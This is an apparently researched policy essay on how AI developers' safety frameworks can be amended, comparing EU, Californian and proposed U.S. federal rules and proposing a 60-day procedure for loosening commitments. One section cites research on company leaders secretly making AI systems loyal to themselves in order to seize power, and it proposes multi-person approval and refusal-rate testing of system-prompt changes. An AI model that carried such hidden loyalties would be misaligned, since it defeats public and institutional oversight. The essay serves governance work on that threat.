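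The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the European Union's rules for revising frameworks. It is part of a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must reassess its framework every 12 months, or earlier if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or isn't being followed. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The company must give the EU's AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming the update. Each company decides what counts as confirmation and describes the process in its framework.

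The European deadline is much shorter than California's and covers every update, however small. But companies send the full text to a regulator, and the public may see less. OpenAI, for example, describes its published Frontier Governance Framework as a summary of the framework it maintains under the code. A company that publishes only a summary could change a detail in the full text without changing the summary.

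Two other parts of the code limit loosening. The yearly assessment must record each instance in which the company did not follow its framework, and the reason. This covers breaches that a changelog would miss because the framework's wording did not change. The code also requires a framework to be at least "state-of-the-art" and allows a company to proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. A company must meet this minimum standard however well it documents its changes, although it makes the initial judgement itself.

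The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter also proposed amending it through regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with contributions from independent experts. Emergency updates could take effect immediately, but only in very rare cases.

### A federal bill with a real waiting period

Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a national law on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers to publish a justification within 30 days after a material modification. It defines such a modification as a "significant change" and leaves the detailed criteria to a Commerce Department official.

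The bill does set a waiting period for changes to a different rule. The same official could raise the thresholds that determine which models and companies the law covers, which would free some developers from its duties. An increase could not take effect until 180 days after the final regulation is published, and it would apply only to obligations that arise after that date.

The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so bringing smaller models under the law would take another act of Congress. That leaves the law open to what political scientists call drift if smaller models become dangerous. A safer design would let the official lower a threshold quickly and raise it slowly.

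The bill would also require large developers to get a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their frameworks. The very largest would also need a licensed outside organisation to judge, at least every six months, whether those frameworks were adequate. These reviewers could criticise a loosened rule, but the company could adopt it without their approval.

The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the areas it covers, so it might displace California's revision duties. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

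| Rule | Before a framework change takes effect | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| California; New York from January 2027 | No wait or outside consent | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days |
| EU code | The company follows its own process for confirming updates | Give the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirmation |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | No wait or outside consent | Publish a justification within 30 days |

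### Separate documents for legal duties and voluntary promises

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets these laws. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The newer document's "Update and approval process" section names nobody who must approve an update. Those who can propose one include the Safety Advisory Group, the head of safety systems and the company's executives. OpenAI's lawyers oversee the process. OpenAI presents material updates "for oversight" to a safety committee of its nonprofit parent's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for complying with the EU code. The document does not specify whether either body sees an update before it takes effect or can block it. OpenAI promises a changelog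 with justifications within 30 days of a material update.

Anthropic has a compliance document alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zhu, the document follows California's wording almost exactly, but adds a changelog to the justification the law requires.

Having two documents clarifies which promises meet a legal duty and which go further, but it may also limit what the law protects. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, so if it loosened a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, it could argue that the state's 30-day duty did not apply. A company could also move a promise from its legal document to its voluntary one without changing the wording, and a good amendment procedure would treat that move as loosening.

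### Proposals for earlier and clearer notice

Zhu proposes an enumeration duty, which would require developers to list each material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stricter or looser. For example, an entry might say that a release rule had changed from "will not release" to "aims not to release" and was now looser. The justification California requires explains why a framework changed, while a list would also show what changed, which developers' own accounts often leave unclear.

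A redline would make such a list easy to check, and Zhu thinks a redline alone could satisfy the duty. But readers would still have to pick out the edits that matter, so a company should publish both. This would take little work, because the staff who wrote the new version should know which promises they meant to change. The list would also help auditors, who might otherwise mistake an already weakened promise for the original standard.

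Critics who learn of a change from a list published afterward have no chance to object before the company makes it. A company could therefore promise a public comment period, publishing a draft revision before deciding on it. There is a reasonable argument for allowing late changes without one, because a company often understands a risk better as a decision approaches and may honestly conclude that its old standard was too strict. But outsiders can't easily distinguish that from a company lowering a standard it is about to miss. Even two weeks of comments would let outside experts examine the new evidence, and would make it harder for a company to loosen a standard just to meet a launch date.

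Comments would not bind the company, and a board that had already made up its mind could ignore them. They would be harder to ignore if the board had to answer the main objections in writing before it voted.

### Who should approve changes to a model's instructions

The researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar have studied how a small group could use AI to seize power. One danger is that a company's leaders secretly make its AI systems loyal to themselves. Requiring several people to approve changes to a model's specification or system prompt would make this harder, as long as at least one of them could refuse the chief executive and keep their job.

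The EU code gives outsiders some information about these instructions but no vote on them. Before a model goes on the market, the company must give the AI Office the model's system prompt and a specification of how the model should behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions. The AI Office can compare later instructions with that record.

A 60-day wait would be too slow for many system prompts. If a chatbot starts praising Hitler, as Grok did in July 2025, the company needs to change the chatbot's instructions within minutes. It could let one engineer delete an instruction or add a restriction immediately, but make the software reject any looser instruction until a second person approves it. The company should also record every change so reviewers can check whether a supposed restriction was really a new permission.

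An instruction can be looser than it sounds, so a company could also test the model before and after the change on the same 1,000 requests that the model ought to refuse. If it refuses 990 under the old instructions and 940 under the new ones, the change has made the model more permissive, and the second approver should see the 50 extra answers. No set of requests can cover everything, so the company would need to add new ones as users found other weaknesses.

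### Two examples of outside approval

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 gave state officials some influence over its governance. Its nonprofit parent is a charity, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware could challenge the plan. They let it go ahead after OpenAI agreed to let a safety committee of the nonprofit halt model releases and to give advance notice of significant governance changes.

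Attorneys general are more independent than most approvers inside a company, because voters elect them and the chief executive cannot dismiss them. But their role at OpenAI concerns the company's structure, so OpenAI can still rewrite a testing rule without their consent. They would also need technical advice to judge such a rule. An AI company without a charity behind it would need a contract or a new law to create an equivalent approver.

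A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, which promotes a book arguing for a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, would make governments the approvers of amendments. Any member state could propose an amendment, but members would consider it only if at least a third of them supported doing so. It would then pass only if every member accepted it. If the treaty's executive council recommended an amendment, however, it would pass unless a member rejected it within 90 days.

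The draft makes technical details easier to change by letting the treaty's agency revise definitions and methods with a majority vote of the executive council. A single government could not stop the agency from updating a measure that new technology had made obsolete. But definitions can determine how strict a treaty is. If one of them set the amount of computing power that counts as a large training run, a majority could permit much larger runs by raising that amount.

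The draft tries to prevent this by requiring a full amendment for any "fundamental" revision of an article's purpose, though members could still disagree about what is fundamental. The draft also requires a full amendment to change the voting procedures, so a majority could not first abolish the unanimity rule and then rewrite the treaty. A company could adopt the draft's easier procedure for technical details, but only for changes that do not make a test easier to pass.

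### A procedure for the developer with the late test

The invented developer has promised: "We will not release a new model until it has passed our biological-weapons test." It could protect that promise with the following procedure:

1. The company lists every commitment that a proposal would change and marks each change as tighter or looser. A commitment that moves in both directions counts as looser. So does one whose direction is in dispute.
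2. Tightening takes effect as soon as the board approves it.
3. Loosening takes 60 days. On day 0 the company publishes a redline, the list and its reasons. Anyone can comment until day 30, when the board and an independent approver vote separately on each commitment. If both agree, the change takes effect on day 60. Either can withdraw consent before then.
4. The independent approver belongs to an outside body, serves a fixed term and sees the test results directly. The company cannot dismiss the approver or make payment depend on the decision. A deputy takes over if the post is empty.
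5. In an emergency, the chief executive and the approver can together loosen a commitment at once and must publish their reasons. The exception expires after 30 days unless the board and the approver confirm it for up to 30 more. The company cannot declare a second emergency on the same facts.
6. A waiver, or a new interpretation that permits what the company used to forbid, counts as loosening. So does moving a commitment to a weaker document or changing this procedure.

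The 60 days include one waiting period before the vote and another after it. The first gives critics time to find mistakes before the directors commit themselves, and the second reduces the effect of present bias.

The approver would have to answer a limited question in writing, such as whether the change leaves the public adequately protected. Otherwise the approver could hold up a harmless correction to win an unrelated concession. The FRONTIER Act's rules for auditors offer a model for keeping the approver independent. An auditor and a developer could not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The developer would still pay for the approver's work, so an outside body should choose the approver.

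### A bad change

It is Wednesday, and the company wants to launch its model the following Tuesday, ahead of a rival, but the biological-weapons test will take three more weeks. The executives propose releasing models that have passed only the first half of the test.

The redline shows the new words, and the list marks the threshold as looser. The change could not take effect for 60 days, but the test will be finished in about 21. Amending the promise would therefore delay the launch by over a month more than keeping it would, so the executives have no reason to pursue the amendment unless they also want a weaker rule for later models. If they do, they must defend it to the board and the approver on day 30, after the Tuesday launch date has passed and the full test results are available.

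The waiting period works so well here because it is longer than the time the test still needs. If the test needed another six months, the executives could save about four months by amending the promise, and the outcome would depend on the approvers.

When a rule is hard to amend, people may reinterpret it instead. The executives might call Tuesday's launch a "preview" and say that the promise covers only a "release". Under the procedure, that new interpretation needs the same 60 days as an amendment. The company would reduce disputes by defining a release with a number, such as access for more than 100 people outside the company.

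The executives could still launch the model, but they would be breaking a clear public promise, and an employee could report the breach without proving that anyone secretly changed the policy.

### A good change

Suppose the company's scientists discover that the test fails any model that can recite an undergraduate textbook. They want to replace it with a better one that measures whether the model helps untrained people with the practical steps where they usually fail.

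The company can split this proposal in two. Adding the new test tightens the rules, so it takes effect at once. Dropping the old test loosens them, because some models that now fail would pass, so that change takes effect after 60 days. In the meantime, the company runs both tests and publishes as much of the comparison as it safely can.

During the comment period, an outside scientist points out that the new test does not measure whether a model can explain why an experiment failed. The company adds questions about this. Because the addition makes the proposal stricter, the waiting period does not restart. The board and the approver approve the proposal on day 30, and the company drops the old test on day 60.

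If every correction took 60 days, a company could keep following rules that its own scientists knew were wrong. A safe model that passes the new test but fails the old one might have to wait two months for no benefit. This delay is a serious drawback in a field where Anthropic has revised its safety policy twice in two months.

The company can reduce this delay by checking its tests earlier, and the 60-day wait gives it a reason to do so. It could have tried the biological-weapons test on older models and found the textbook problem months before a finished model depended on the result. It could also set a shorter wait, such as 14 days, for commitments that would do little harm if broken, like those on report formatting. The policy should name those commitments in advance, because executives would otherwise be tempted to call an important rule minor when they wanted to change it.

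The company would have to accept that a 60-day wait will delay some good corrections to the biological-weapons rule. The right length depends on how often the company's tests turn out to be wrong and how much harm a weak test could do. Nobody has measured either well enough to calculate it, so the company should record how many corrections the procedure delays and review the length after a year or two.

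### An emergency

Suppose users discover a way to make the company's current model give dangerous biological advice. The new model blocks the method, but its test will take three more weeks. The company could withdraw the current model until then, but hospitals use it to monitor patients and cannot replace it immediately.

The chief executive calls the approver that afternoon. They agree that the new model may replace the old one for those hospitals only, and they publish their reasons without describing the dangerous method. The exception lasts 30 days, so it expires about nine days after the test finishes. If the model passes, the company no longer needs the exception. If it fails, the company can use the remaining days to help the hospitals switch to something else, though the approver can end the exception sooner.

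The policy should define an emergency as a situation in which following the rule would put people in greater danger than suspending it. The definition should exclude the loss of customers or revenue, so a rival's launch would not qualify. Executives could still exaggerate a danger, so the approver must agree to the exception, and it must expire.

The FRONTIER Act uses similar limits for emergency orders against developers. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the government could not issue another on substantially the same facts. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new written finding based on the situation at the time. These limits protect companies from the government, but applying them to a company's own exceptions would protect the public and help prevent an exception from outlasting its reason, as happened with the EU's budget rules.

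### Vague promises and weak first drafts

A procedure that makes precise promises hard to loosen gives companies a reason to write vague ones. If raising an access limit from 100 people to 1,000 takes 60 days and an outsider's consent, a company may prefer to promise "appropriately limited access", which it can reinterpret without changing the text. Reinterpretation also counts as loosening under the procedure, but reviewers would struggle to prove that such a vague phrase ever had a stricter meaning.

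Outside standards can help make rules less vague. The EU code generally requires companies to define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. A regulator could reject "appropriately limited access" as a release rule for the same reason it would reject a risk level nobody could measure. The company could also publish examples with each promise, such as three launches it would count as releases and three it would not. These would make a convenient reinterpretation easier to recognise later.

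A company may also keep its first draft weak because it expects the rules to be hard to loosen later. Suppose that a proposed new test has a one-in-four chance of proving useless, and that the company loses 8 units for each month a useless test stays in force. If removing the test takes two months, the procedure adds an expected loss of 0.25 × 2 × 8, or 4 units. If the test otherwise has an expected net benefit of 3 units, a company that weighs only these figures will not adopt it.

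A trial period would avoid much of that problem. During a new commitment's first six months, the board could drop it by an ordinary vote. After that, the full procedure would apply. The company could not drop the commitment while a finished model's result under it was pending, because executives would be most tempted to do so then. The trial would apply only to new commitments, and if the board dropped one that had replaced an older rule, the older rule would return.

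Trials would not help if a company wanted weak rules from the start. Making rules harder to amend preserves whatever standard the company begins with, so a law would have to set the minimum.

### Making the procedure binding

The board could still try to abolish the whole procedure, so somebody outside the company needs the power to stop it.

California's law may already offer a way to provide that power. It requires a developer to describe in its framework how it revisits and updates the framework, and to comply with the framework. If the invented developer included its 60-day procedure, repealing the procedure overnight would arguably violate the compliance requirement, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. The developer could reply that the law lets it change its framework and publish a justification afterwards. A court would have to decide whether that general permission overrides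 the developer's own stricter procedure.

Lawmakers could add one sentence saying that a developer may change its framework only by the procedure described in the version in force. Companies could still choose their own procedures, and some would choose weak ones. But a company that had promised a waiting period could no longer cancel it and loosen a safety rule on the same day.

A contract could serve a similar purpose where no such law exists. The developer and the outside body that supplies the approver could agree that neither may change the procedure alone, and that the outside body may ask a court to enforce the agreement. The outside body would need enough money to bring a case and enough independence from the developer to be willing to bring it. If it relied on the developer for most of its income, it might prefer to renegotiate.
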